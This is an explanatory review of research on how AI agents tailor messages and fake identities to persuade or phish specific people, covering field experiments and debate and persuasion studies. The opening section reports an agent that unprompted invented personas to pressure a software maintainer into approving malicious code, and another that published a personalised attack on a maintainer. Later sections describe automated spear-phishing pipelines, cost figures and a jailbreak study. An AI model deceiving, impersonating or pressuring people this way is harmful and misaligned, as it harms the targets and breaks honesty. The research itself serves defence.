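# How AI agents tailor language and identity to persuade specific people

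## What tailoring to a person means and how its effect is measured

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise. One model researched the people who maintain a real software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving malicious code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). It therefore matters both how much more persuasive these tactics make a message and when a model will use them without being asked.

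Tailoring means changing a message, or its apparent sender, because of something the sender knows or infers about the recipient. A fraudster who studies one victim for weeks does this by hand. A language model can do it cheaply for every name on a list. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or email, that works through many steps towards a goal. It can also look a person up, open an account under a chosen name, write to them, read the reply and adjust its approach.

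### Social engineering, phishing and personas

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into acting against their own or their organisation's interest. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists narrow definitions that cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. It also lists a broader one that includes fraud and unauthorised access, and describes the method as "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust". The broader definition is more useful here because a developer who approves bad code has not revealed a secret. The definition should also include pressure, which can work without any false statements. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personalised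 attack on him to make him change his mind.

Phishing is social engineering by message, usually to get a click, a password or a payment. Nearly all of the eight definitions in NIST's *phishing* describe a false sender or a fake website. But a false identity alone does not make a message tailored, because a scammer posing as a bank can send the same words to a million people.

Spear phishing is phishing written for one particular recipient, but sources differ on whether the recipient must be a person. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* reserves the term for attacks on specific individuals, while TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks* also allows an organisation as the target. The narrower sense fits questions about tailoring to people, because an email that would suit anyone on a company's payroll meets TechTarget's definition but reflects no knowledge of any one person. Spear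 phishing can also have goals other than obtaining a password. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, applies the term to targeted emails that pushed recipients to accept a code change.

A persona is an invented identity, with a name, background and manner, that someone presents as a real person. If an email impersonates an existing bank or colleague, a recipient who doubts it can call them to check, but a persona has no real counterpart who could deny sending it.

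### Four kinds of tailoring

A sender can tailor a message by content, which means including facts about the recipient's job, interests or recent activity. Tailoring by language means writing in the language the recipient knows best. Tailoring by culture means adapting forms of address, politeness norms and shared references, which doesn't require changing the language. Tailoring by identity means changing who the sender appears to be.

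Marta Zielińska, an invented recipient, keeps the books at a furniture maker in Poznań and gave a talk on sales tax at a trade meeting last month. Somebody wants her to read a shared document and comment on it by Friday. The request is the same in every version below.

| Version | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|
| Untailored | Plain English, a general greeting, a reason that would suit any office worker, a sender with no tie to her |
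| Tailored by content | The message mentions her talk and gives it as the reason for asking her |
| Tailored by language | The same general message, in Polish |
| Tailored by culture | The message stays in English but addresses her as formally as a Polish stranger would, and fits the deadline around a Polish public holiday |
| Tailored by identity | The text stays general, but the sender appears to be a bookkeeper at another furniture maker in the region |

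These four kinds of tailoring can be defined separately, but in practice changing one tends to involve the others. Polish grammar makes a writer choose between formal and familiar address, so switching to Polish also forces a cultural choice. A fellow bookkeeper is a plausible sender only because someone first found out what Marta does for a living. An experiment that uses all four at once can measure their combined effect, but not how much each one contributes.

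Researching a person counts as tailoring only if it changes the message or the identity the sender presents. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent in the UK test studied developers' public profiles before it wrote to them under fabricated identities. That alone doesn't show that the agent tailored its messages or identities to them.

Fluent writing is different from tailoring. A model that corrects the spelling in a message improves it for every reader. When OpenAI disabled accounts whose owners had used its models for phishing and scripting, it attributed the advantage they sought to "linguistic fluency, localization, and persistence". Only localization, which fits a text to a region, is close to tailoring. As a rough test, a message is not tailored if it could be sent to someone else without changes.

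Group targeting is harder to distinguish from tailoring. A message written for all Polish bookkeepers may fit Marta fairly well, even though its author has never heard of her. Choices based on language and culture are especially hard to classify, because a sender usually infers these traits from group membership, often from a surname alone. The inference can be wrong. A Marta Zielińska who grew up in Leeds might read Polish slowly and find the formality odd. It seems fair to call the choice tailoring if the sender makes it for this recipient and would have chosen differently for her neighbour, and group targeting if everyone in the category gets the same text. Some cases will fall in between.

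Tailoring can be honest. A doctor who chooses simpler words for a frightened patient is tailoring, because she changes her message based on something she knows about the recipient. Unlike a fraudster, she could tell the patient exactly what she did and why, and the simpler wording would work just as well. Marta's supposed colleague could not disclose the tailoring without losing its effect. Tailoring by content, language or culture can pass or fail this disclosure test, depending on its purpose. Tailoring by identity can also pass, as when the doctor mentions that she is a parent, provided that she is one. A persona always fails, because it works only while the recipient believes it is a person.

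### What the instructions ask for

The same tailored email can come out of quite different instructions, and it says different things about the model in each case.

An operator may choose to tailor a message, give the model a profile of the reader, and tell it to write for that person. Most deliberate misuse probably works this way. For example, Google describes language models as essential tools that government-backed hacking groups use for "targeting" and for producing "nuanced phishing lures".

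An operator may instead ask the model only to persuade someone, for example to donate or to change their mind about a tax. The model may have details about that person but no instruction to use them. If it uses them, it has chosen tailoring as a way to reach a goal that a human set.

The operator may also set a goal that doesn't mention persuasion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's follow-up to its July test, reproduce the model's standing instructions. These cast the model as a contestant in a "capture the flag" contest, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden string of text. The model is told to find and submit the string and to "try different methods" when one fails, with no mention of persuading anybody. An agent with such instructions takes one unrequested step by approaching a person and another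 by tailoring the approach to that person. Unprompted tailoring is tailoring by an agent that was not instructed to tailor or to persuade anyone. However, AISI had not told the agent to avoid social engineering, and it lists this among the causes of the incident.

These differences in instruction matter because a model's capability, what it can do when asked, is different from its propensity, what it tends to do unasked. A researcher who wants to know how persuasive a model's tailored emails can be should ask for the best ones it can write, but the results won't show whether the model would write such an email while doing another job. To measure that, the researcher has to assign the other job without mentioning persuasion and count how often the model tries it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues took this approach with eight models in 100 simulated hacking scenarios, recording how often a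 model created a fake identity, influenced a human reviewer or tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Tests in which the operator asks for persuasion but not for tailoring fall in between, because they show a propensity to tailor only when persuasion is already the aim.

A low rate in a propensity test is hard to interpret because it can reflect a model's unwillingness, its inability, or its suspicion that it is being tested. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in any run. The reasons for stopping in GPT-5.5's written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, while those in Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might therefore not have stopped, and Opus 5.5 may have held back partly because it suspected a test.

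### What studies count as success

Click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link in a message. It is easy to collect, and it measures what people do in their own inboxes, often without knowing they are being measured. But clicking takes little commitment, and some people click out of curiosity and then leave. Security software that opens links automatically can also inflate the rate. Under most of NIST's definitions, the purpose of phishing is to obtain information, and a recipient who has only clicked has not yet given any.

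Researchers usually measure change of opinion by asking people to rate their view on a scale, say from 0 to 100, before and after they read a message or talk with a model. These ratings can detect small shifts that would never show up in behaviour. But participants risk nothing by reporting a change, and a rating taken two minutes after a conversation may not hold a month later.

Another measure is how much money a person gives in response to the message. Experimenters often give participants a small bonus and let them pass some of it on. The choice involves real money, but the stakes are far lower than in an actual fraud. The last measure, compliance, is whether the person did what the message asked, such as sending a file, approving a change or making a call. It comes closest to the harm people worry about, but it depends heavily on the request, and when few people comply, a study needs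 many recipients to detect a difference.

None of these measures can substitute for another, because tailoring may affect one step in the chain and not the next. A familiar-looking sender might get more people to open a message and click without getting more of them to do what it asks. A well-aimed argument might shift ratings by several points among people who still would not give any money. In the July test, one member of the public ran the agent's code because they suspected it was malicious, and did so inside a sealed environment. That would be a success for the agent if the measure were code execution, but a failure if it were compliance.

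A change of five points on an opinion scale cannot be converted into a change of five percentage points in click rate. Even within one measure, rises from 2% to 4% and from 40% to 42% are both two percentage points, but the first doubles the number of victims.

### The tailoring effect

Whatever the outcome, the quantity of interest is what tailoring adds. A researcher assigns recipients at random to groups, or arms, sends tailored messages to one arm and untailored messages to another, and keeps the author the same in both. The tailoring effect is the difference:

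tailoring effect = average outcome with tailored messages from author A − average outcome with untailored messages from author A

The condition about the author is easy to skip. Suppose that a study sends generic emails by human writers to one arm and tailored emails by a language model to another, and finds click rates of 10% and 20%. It is tempting to say that AI tailoring doubled the click rate. But two things changed between the arms, the author and the tailoring. To separate them the study needs the other two combinations as well. With invented figures for 1,000 recipients in each arm:

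| Author | Untailored | Tailored | Tailoring effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Language model | 16% | 20% | 4 points |

The model's generic emails drew 16%, so six of the ten points come from the change of author and four from the model's tailoring. If its generic emails had drawn 20%, tailoring would have added nothing, and if they had drawn 8%, it would have added twelve points. The results of the original two-arm study would have been 10% and 20% in all three cases. The full table also shows that the human writers gained slightly more from tailoring than the model did, which could not be inferred from the two-arm result.

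Even when the same author writes both the tailored and untailored messages, they can differ in length. A model with a page of facts about Marta will tend to write her a longer email, and length alone may change how people respond. One remedy is to match the arms for length. Another is to add an arm whose recipients get messages written for somebody else, with just as much detail but the wrong detail. If those do as well as the tailored ones, the effect comes from the messages being specific rather than from their fit to the recipient. The choice of baseline matters even more for tailoring by language. Comparing Polish with English measures something like familiarity or trust if Marta reads English comfortably, but if she hardly reads it, most of the difference will come from her understanding the request in Polish.

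Chance also affects the result, especially in small studies. With 1,000 recipients in each arm, the model's four-point tailoring effect has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 7.5 points. With 100 in each arm, the interval around the same effect would be about minus 7 to plus 15 points, so the study could not distinguish a large benefit from no benefit or a modest loss.

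## Phishing emails written for one recipient

Researchers have measured the effect of tailoring on behaviour most directly in phishing, because a tracked link records who clicked. Since 2023, several groups have sent real people phishing emails written by language models and counted the clicks. Click rates for tailored AI emails range from 10% in the largest study to 54% in a much smaller one.

### From an address to an email

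The systems in these studies start with a person's name or email address and search the public web for pages about them, such as a staff directory or a professional profile. A model reads the pages, discards anything that seems to be about someone else, and summarizes the rest in a profile of the person's job, interests and probable language. Before writing the email, a model picks a sender the person might expect to hear from and a pretext, the cover story that gives them a reason to click.

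Mistakes in early steps make later steps less accurate. *Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2025), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested the steps of one such system separately. The writing step produced coherent emails in 93.5% of cases, but the step that determined the recipient's full name was right in only 50.7%. The topic the system chose suited the profile it had found 85.5% of the time, but suited the real person only 50.5% of the time.

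### The Braunschweig experiment

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the largest test. The researchers worked with TU Braunschweig, a German university, and included 7,741 employees, among them researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. A web search on each email address found public information about 4,010 of them. The other 3,731 could receive only generic emails.

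The experiment ran inside the university's mandatory phishing training, so the researchers did not ask for individual consent and employees could not opt out. The university's administration and its personnel council, an elected staff body, had approved the training. The council insisted on anonymous click data so that no one could face consequences for clicking. The researchers read every email beforehand and removed four. They kept personal data on their own servers and deleted it at the end. A week before the first phishing email, all staff received a briefing that announced the exercise, linked to training material and told them to delete anything suspicious. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the exercise.

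The experiment had four arms:

- The generic human email was a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service, based on a template from earlier trainings.
- OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the generic AI email, an invitation to a staff survey, which the researchers picked from three drafts.
- Small open models, running on the researchers' own hardware, produced the tailored AI emails. Llama 3.2 extracted the facts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the profiles, and Phi-4 chose the sender and wrote the email. Most were about conferences, collaborations or seminars.
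- A senior security researcher wrote the tailored human emails to 100 randomly chosen people, with five minutes of reading and two minutes of writing for each.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored, AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored, human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

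The 10.0% click rate for the tailored AI emails is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it is 10.4%.

The generic AI email appeared in both English and the local language. The model wrote each tailored email in one of the two, guided by the invented sender's languages and any hint in the profile about the recipient's preference. Because the emails also differed in other ways, the results cannot show whether the choice of language mattered.

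### What tailoring added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by a language model almost triples the click rate. However, that ratio compares people who have a public profile with a group that received generic emails and consisted mostly of people without one. Even when the generic AI email was the same, 6.8% of recipients with public information clicked, compared with 3.2% of those without.

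The researchers had anticipated this problem. They set aside 600 randomly chosen people with public information and sent them the generic emails, half of them the human version and half the AI version. With these controls, the appendix to their paper contains all four combinations of author and tailoring for comparable people:

| Author | Untailored | Tailored | Tailoring effect |
|---|---|---|---|
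| Human | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 24.2% (24 of 99) | 19.3 points |
| Language model | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 3.6 points |

In this comparison, the model's tailoring multiplied clicks by about 1.5. Even this estimate is uncertain because the control group produced only 18 clicks. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.6-point increase runs from about zero to between six and seven points. The human writer's tailoring had an effect about five times as large. Its interval is also wide, at roughly 10 to 28 points, but is well above zero.

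Neither row measures only the effect of tailoring. GPT-4o wrote the generic AI email and a much smaller model wrote the tailored ones, which probably makes the effect of AI tailoring look smaller than it was. The generic human email resembled messages that staff had already seen in training, which probably makes the effect of human tailoring look larger. The emails also differed in subject, and a survey, a password reset and a conference invitation appeal to different people regardless of personal detail. The controls are still a better guide to the effect of tailoring than the headline ratio.

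### Smaller studies with higher click rates

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues obtained far higher rates in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), whose results first appeared in a 2024 preprint. They recruited 101 people, mostly students and others around universities, through flyers and mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their affiliation and field, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups.

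The control group received an email adapted from real spam about a paid research workshop, and 12% clicked. Emails written by human experts had a 54% click rate, as did those from a fully automated system in which GPT-4o researched the recipients and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. With human corrections, the system's click rate was 56%. The researchers rated 88% of the automatic profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described the wrong person.

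These rates are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. The fully automated emails drew clicks from 14 of 26 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 71%. Their advantage over the control group is 42 points, with an interval of roughly 20 to 65, so the tailored emails clearly did better than the spam. The rates for the model and the human experts are almost identical, but the interval around the difference extends about 28 points in either direction, so the data are also consistent with a large advantage for either one.

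The human experts also didn't tailor to individuals. They sent the same email, about an interdisciplinary research project, to all 24 people in their group. In 11 copies, a formatting error turned a long block of text into one large link, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 people who saw the email as intended, five clicked, or 38%. No group received a generic email by Claude, so the 42-point gap over the control combines the effects of a better writer, a more attractive offer and the tailoring.

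An earlier experiment by Heiding's group, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared GPT-4's emails with ones that humans wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant. Among 112 participants, GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 37%, the human-written ones 74%, and emails made by combining the two methods 62%, according to *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*.

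*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails aimed at older people as a group, so it doesn't show whether tailoring emails to individuals works better. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters, whose reporters picked nine messages that seemed likely to fool older people in general. The test had no untailored arm for comparison. The emails went to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The Reuters report, republished by Carrier Management (2025), compares this with the security firm Proofpoint's figure of 5.8% for test emails that its clients sent to their own employees. But the 11% counts people, and each of them received up to three emails. The rate per email was 12 in 268, or 4.5%, which is slightly below Proofpoint's figure.

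### Which details make a difference

More personal information does not reliably produce more clicks. Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups of about equal size by the length of the profile that the model had written about them. Tailoring seems to have worked on people with short and medium profiles and hardly at all on those with long ones:

| Profile length | Generic AI email | Tailored AI email | Difference |
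|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.6% | 12.7% | 5.1 points |
| Medium | 7.2% | 12.1% | 4.8 points |
| Long | 5.6% | 6.3% | 0.7 points |

The researchers attribute this to the models paraphrasing long profiles and drifting from the facts, whereas a short profile gave them two or three details that they used directly. Their evidence is suggestive, but the difference is small. The median share of profile words that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. Another explanation is that people with a large public presence get more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them. The experiment could not separate these explanations, because the researchers could not assign people a public presence at random.

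Maroni examined which details mattered, using a system that started with only an email address and wrote to 28 computer science students who had volunteered. Eight clicked (29%), compared with one (4%) of 28 engineering students from the university's phishing awareness programme, who all received the same generic email. The 25-point gap can't be attributed to tailoring alone, because volunteers may differ from students in an awareness programme and the generic email was adapted from a real phishing message.

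The thesis is more informative than its size suggests because the system sometimes chose poor topics. The topic matched the recipient's real interests in 14 of the 28 emails, and seven of those recipients clicked. It was irrelevant or generic in the other 14, and only one recipient clicked. This comparison is close to a test against emails written for somebody else, since all the emails had the same author and much the same style. If topic made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. However, the system may have found better topics for students who are more active online and readier to click.

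The effect of using the correct name is less certain. The email addressed 23 students by the correct name and five by the wrong one, and all eight clicks came from the 23. Maroni treats a correct name as a necessary condition. That is plausible, but even if names had no effect, there would be about a 16% chance that none of the five clicked.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail phishing emails included about their recipients. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write all the emails, at four levels of detail. The first level mentioned only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's name and a shared project. Each participant saw about eight emails, two at each level, and said what they would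 do with each.

The share of participants who said they would open the link was 32% at the first level, 36% at the second and third, and 43% at the fourth. Adding job responsibilities to name and title made no measurable difference. The clearest increase came with the coworker and the project. An outsider would find these facts hardest to collect, but here the participants had supplied them. Participants knew the phishing was simulated and only said what they would do, so the differences between levels are more useful than the rates themselves. Wrong or vague details made some messages less convincing, which fits Maroni's result.

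### Why 54% and 10% can both be right

The two main studies asked similar questions of very different people under very different conditions.

| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | University employees in mandatory training | Paid volunteers, mostly around universities |
| What they expected | A phishing exercise | Targeted marketing emails |
| What the system started from | An email address | Name, affiliation and field |
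| Models | Small open models | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Spam filters | The university let the emails through | Ordinary filters applied |
| Click rate for generic emails | About 4% | 12% |

The recipients' expectations probably explain much of the difference. Staff in Braunschweig had just received instructions to delete suspicious emails. Heiding and colleagues' participants had agreed to receive messages based on what they had told the researchers, so they roughly expected a message about their field. An offer of research work also suits a student better than an administrator.

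Spam filtering explains little of the gap and, if anything, should have favoured the Braunschweig emails. When Czybik and colleagues later exposed their emails to the university's filter, it flagged one of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues had no special access to inboxes, but they dropped or reworded control messages that filters blocked in pilot tests because they wanted to measure people's reactions.

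Comparing click rates on generic emails helps to separate the effect of a receptive audience from that of an effective email. Participants in the smaller study clicked on generic emails about three times as often as the Braunschweig staff did, so some of the 54% click rate reflects who they were and what they expected. But they also clicked on tailored emails more than four times as often as generic ones, compared with one and a half times as often at Braunschweig. Better models, more reliable starting information and a weak control email could each explain some of that difference. No study has varied these one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

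The Braunschweig rate is the better starting point for an employer estimating how many staff would click. It may be too low for a workplace that has had no warning, since people without a prior briefing clicked more in an experiment cited by Czybik and colleagues. The 54% rate is closer to what a good email can achieve with people already open to such an offer.

### Skilled writers and cheap ones

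The evidence on whether models match skilled humans is mixed. In the Braunschweig study, the human writer drew more than twice as many clicks as the models, using the same kind of public information and the same list of invented senders. But the study compared one expert with small models, and in a brief trial with consenting volunteers, the researchers found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than those models. Heiding and colleagues tested stronger models, which tied with human experts, but the experts had written one email for all recipients.

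Hoxhunt has compared AI phishing emails with those of its human experts over a longer period. SecurityWeek reports that the AI emails were 31% less effective than the experts' in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. The trend is consistent with the improvement in models, but Hoxhunt sells phishing training and so has a commercial interest in the threat. All of these tests used models that are now well out of date, so they are more likely to understate than overstate what a current model could do.

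The difference in time and cost is much clearer. Czybik and colleagues' system took about 50 hours on one graphics processor to produce emails for 4,010 people, or 45 seconds each, while the human writer needed seven minutes per email. Searching and computing cost about $120, or $0.03 per email. Heiding and colleagues' automated system cost about $0.04 per email, and doing the same work by hand for four people took 34 minutes per person.

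The cost per click is the cost of an email divided by the share of recipients who click. The human figures below are based on seven minutes of work at the two hourly wages Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 for the world average.

| Tailored email | Cost per email | Clicks per email sent | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Czybik and colleagues | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 |
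| AI, Heiding and colleagues | $0.04 | 54% | $0.07 |
| Human, Czybik and colleagues, US wage | $4.03 | 24% | $16.80 |
| Human, Czybik and colleagues, world average wage | $0.26 | 24% | $1.09 |

The human writer spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In that time, the automated system could have written about 930 emails and got more than 90 clicks. A sender with a long list would choose the automated system, even though each of its emails is less likely to get a click. A sender targeting one particular person, such as a finance director, would still choose the skilled human if the Braunschweig rates applied, because a few dollars of labour hardly matter for a single target.

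Cheap clicks do not guarantee a profit. Heiding and colleagues estimate a fraudster's earnings with a simple model:

profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − fixed cost per email) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in money for the fraudster, and the wage is what the fraudster could earn in an ordinary job. The estimate uses a payoff of $136 and allows 30 minutes of human time for an expert's email and one minute for an automated one. With a conversion rate of 2.35% and US wages, the expert ends up $31 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job, while the user of the automated system ends up $66 better off.

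That conclusion depends heavily on the 54% click rate. If the same formula uses the Braunschweig rate of 10.4%, the user of the automated system loses about $18 an hour at US wages and gains about $15 at the world average wage. Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building such a system costs about $16,000. At their click rate and the world average wage, the builder recovers this after 9,878 targets, but at the Braunschweig rate it would take about 66,000. Automated tailoring is more profitable than tailoring by hand in every version of the calculation, but whether it pays better than honest work depends on local wages and the choice of targets.

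### From clicks to losses

All of these studies can be criticised for measuring clicks, which do not always lead to losses. Even a recipient who hands over information may lose nothing. One volunteer who clicked in the Reuters test, an 85-year-old retired physician, had earlier given his card details to a real delivery-fee scam, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, draws on 2.47 million simulated attacks to argue that organisations should measure leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks.

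The click rate of a phishing email overstates the recipient's chance of being robbed. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many phishing clicks lead to a payoff, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry. At the median rate of 2.35%, a fraudster would need about 43 clicks for one payoff.

The usual defense of clicks as a measure of relative harm assumes that the same share of clicks leads to losses for tailored and generic emails. If so, tailoring raises losses by the same factor as clicks. But the share could be higher or lower for tailored emails. A recipient convinced by an accurate email may stay convinced on the next page, while one who clicked out of interest in a conference may leave as soon as the page asks for a password. The experiments here ended at the click, so they don't show which happens more often.

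An attacker who wants to enter an organisation needs only one success, which makes tailoring less important when the organisation is large. Suppose that 2.35% of clicks succeed and that recipients act independently. With 1,000 recipients, the like-for-like Braunschweig click rates give an attacker about a 91% chance of at least one success with tailored emails and 80% with generic ones. With 100 recipients, the chances are about 22% and 15%. Tailoring makes a bigger proportional difference when the list is short, which is also when a human writer can still compete.

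Counting clicks can also understate the harm, because people who delete a phishing email without reporting it don't warn their colleagues. In Francia and colleagues' survey, among people who did not intend to click, the share who would report the message fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and more said they would just delete it.

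## Whether personal details make arguments more persuasive

Unlike a phishing email, which only has to get a click, an argument has to change what someone thinks, or get them to act, while they are weighing the reasons. Language models can do this without knowing anything about the person in advance. In the largest experiments, adding personal details increased persuasion by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

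### Two early answers

Two papers from 2024 seemed to contradict each other. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that personalised messages written by OpenAI's ChatGPT had more influence than non-personalised ones, based on seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first study, the older model GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts from one-line prompts, for example one advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants rated which advert in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test.

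People tended to prefer the advert that matched their personality. For each additional standard deviation of extraversion, preference for the extravert's advert was 0.40 standard deviations stronger. Openness and conscientiousness showed similar effects, but agreeableness showed none. A repeat with 471 people found the same pattern with smaller effects, such as 0.29 for extraversion.

This design probably overstates what a persuader would gain from tailoring. Participants compared an advert for people like them with one for their opposites, not with a good general advert. They also judged only which advert worked better, which they could do without wanting an iPhone any more themselves.

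Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored messages with untargeted ones. They gave GPT-4 each participant's demographic details and had it write a political message for that person on the spot. Both kinds of message were persuasive, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into this, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected other experiments to find some benefit from tailoring.

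### What the 64% figure means

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people in the United States with either GPT-4 or another participant. Each pair spent ten minutes arguing opposite sides of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people defended a view they did not hold. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to choose persuasive arguments.

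Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The outcome was the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent's side afterward. The baseline was a debate between two people without personal details.

| Opponent | Change in odds from the baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
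| GPT-4 without personal details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 64% figure is another way to express the last row. It compares people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal details with people who debated a human who did not. If each person in the first group is paired with each person in the second, and pairs with equally persuasive opponents are left out, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the remaining pairs. This figure comes from the odds ratio of 1.812, since 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It would be 50% if the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive overall.

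The figure compares GPT-4 with humans, so it doesn't measure the share of people GPT-4 persuaded or what the personal details added. Later papers often omit these conditions. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* says GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, without mentioning ties, and *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) rounds the figure to "roughly two-thirds of trials".

The original paper reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal details than without them, and that the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in that result in September 2026. The corrected difference in odds is +48.7% (interval −2.9% to +127.6%, p = 0.07). This is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive with personal details than without them in about 60% of untied pairs (interval 49% to 69%),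 using the same conversion as for the headline figure. The best estimate is therefore a sizeable effect of tailoring, but each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, and the data are also consistent with no effect.

Human debaters got no measurable benefit from the same six facts, perhaps because they had little time to read and use them. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the facts, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that any benefit came from the issues it chose to raise. That choice may have been unusually important in this format, because the prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, which left little room for other points.

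### Tailoring compared with model size, training and information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect a much smaller effect. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

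The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own written explanation of it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party.
- They trained a separate model to predict which reply would persuade the person most, and had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies, with or without the same personal information.

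Across all methods and experiments, tailoring added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Points added on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
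| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Letting a trained predictor choose the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal information increased a model's effect by about 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect much better. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so the whole tailoring effect equaled that of roughly one and a half extra claims. The claims didn't have to be true. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims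 fell from 78% to 62%.

Two of the persuasion strategies in these experiments also involved tailoring. Moral reframing fits an argument to the listener's core values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before making an argument. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, possibly because a model that uses its turns to ask questions has fewer left for facts.

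These results are consistent with the debate experiment, because the corrected interval for GPT-4's tailoring effect is wide enough to include a very small gain. The larger study is the better guide to long political conversations, but the debates leave open the possibility that tailoring has a larger effect when a persuader can say only a little.

### Expert persuaders against models that used facts

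Researchers from the University of Oxford, AISI, Stanford and the London School of Economics compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Three experiments measured opinions on UK policies on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

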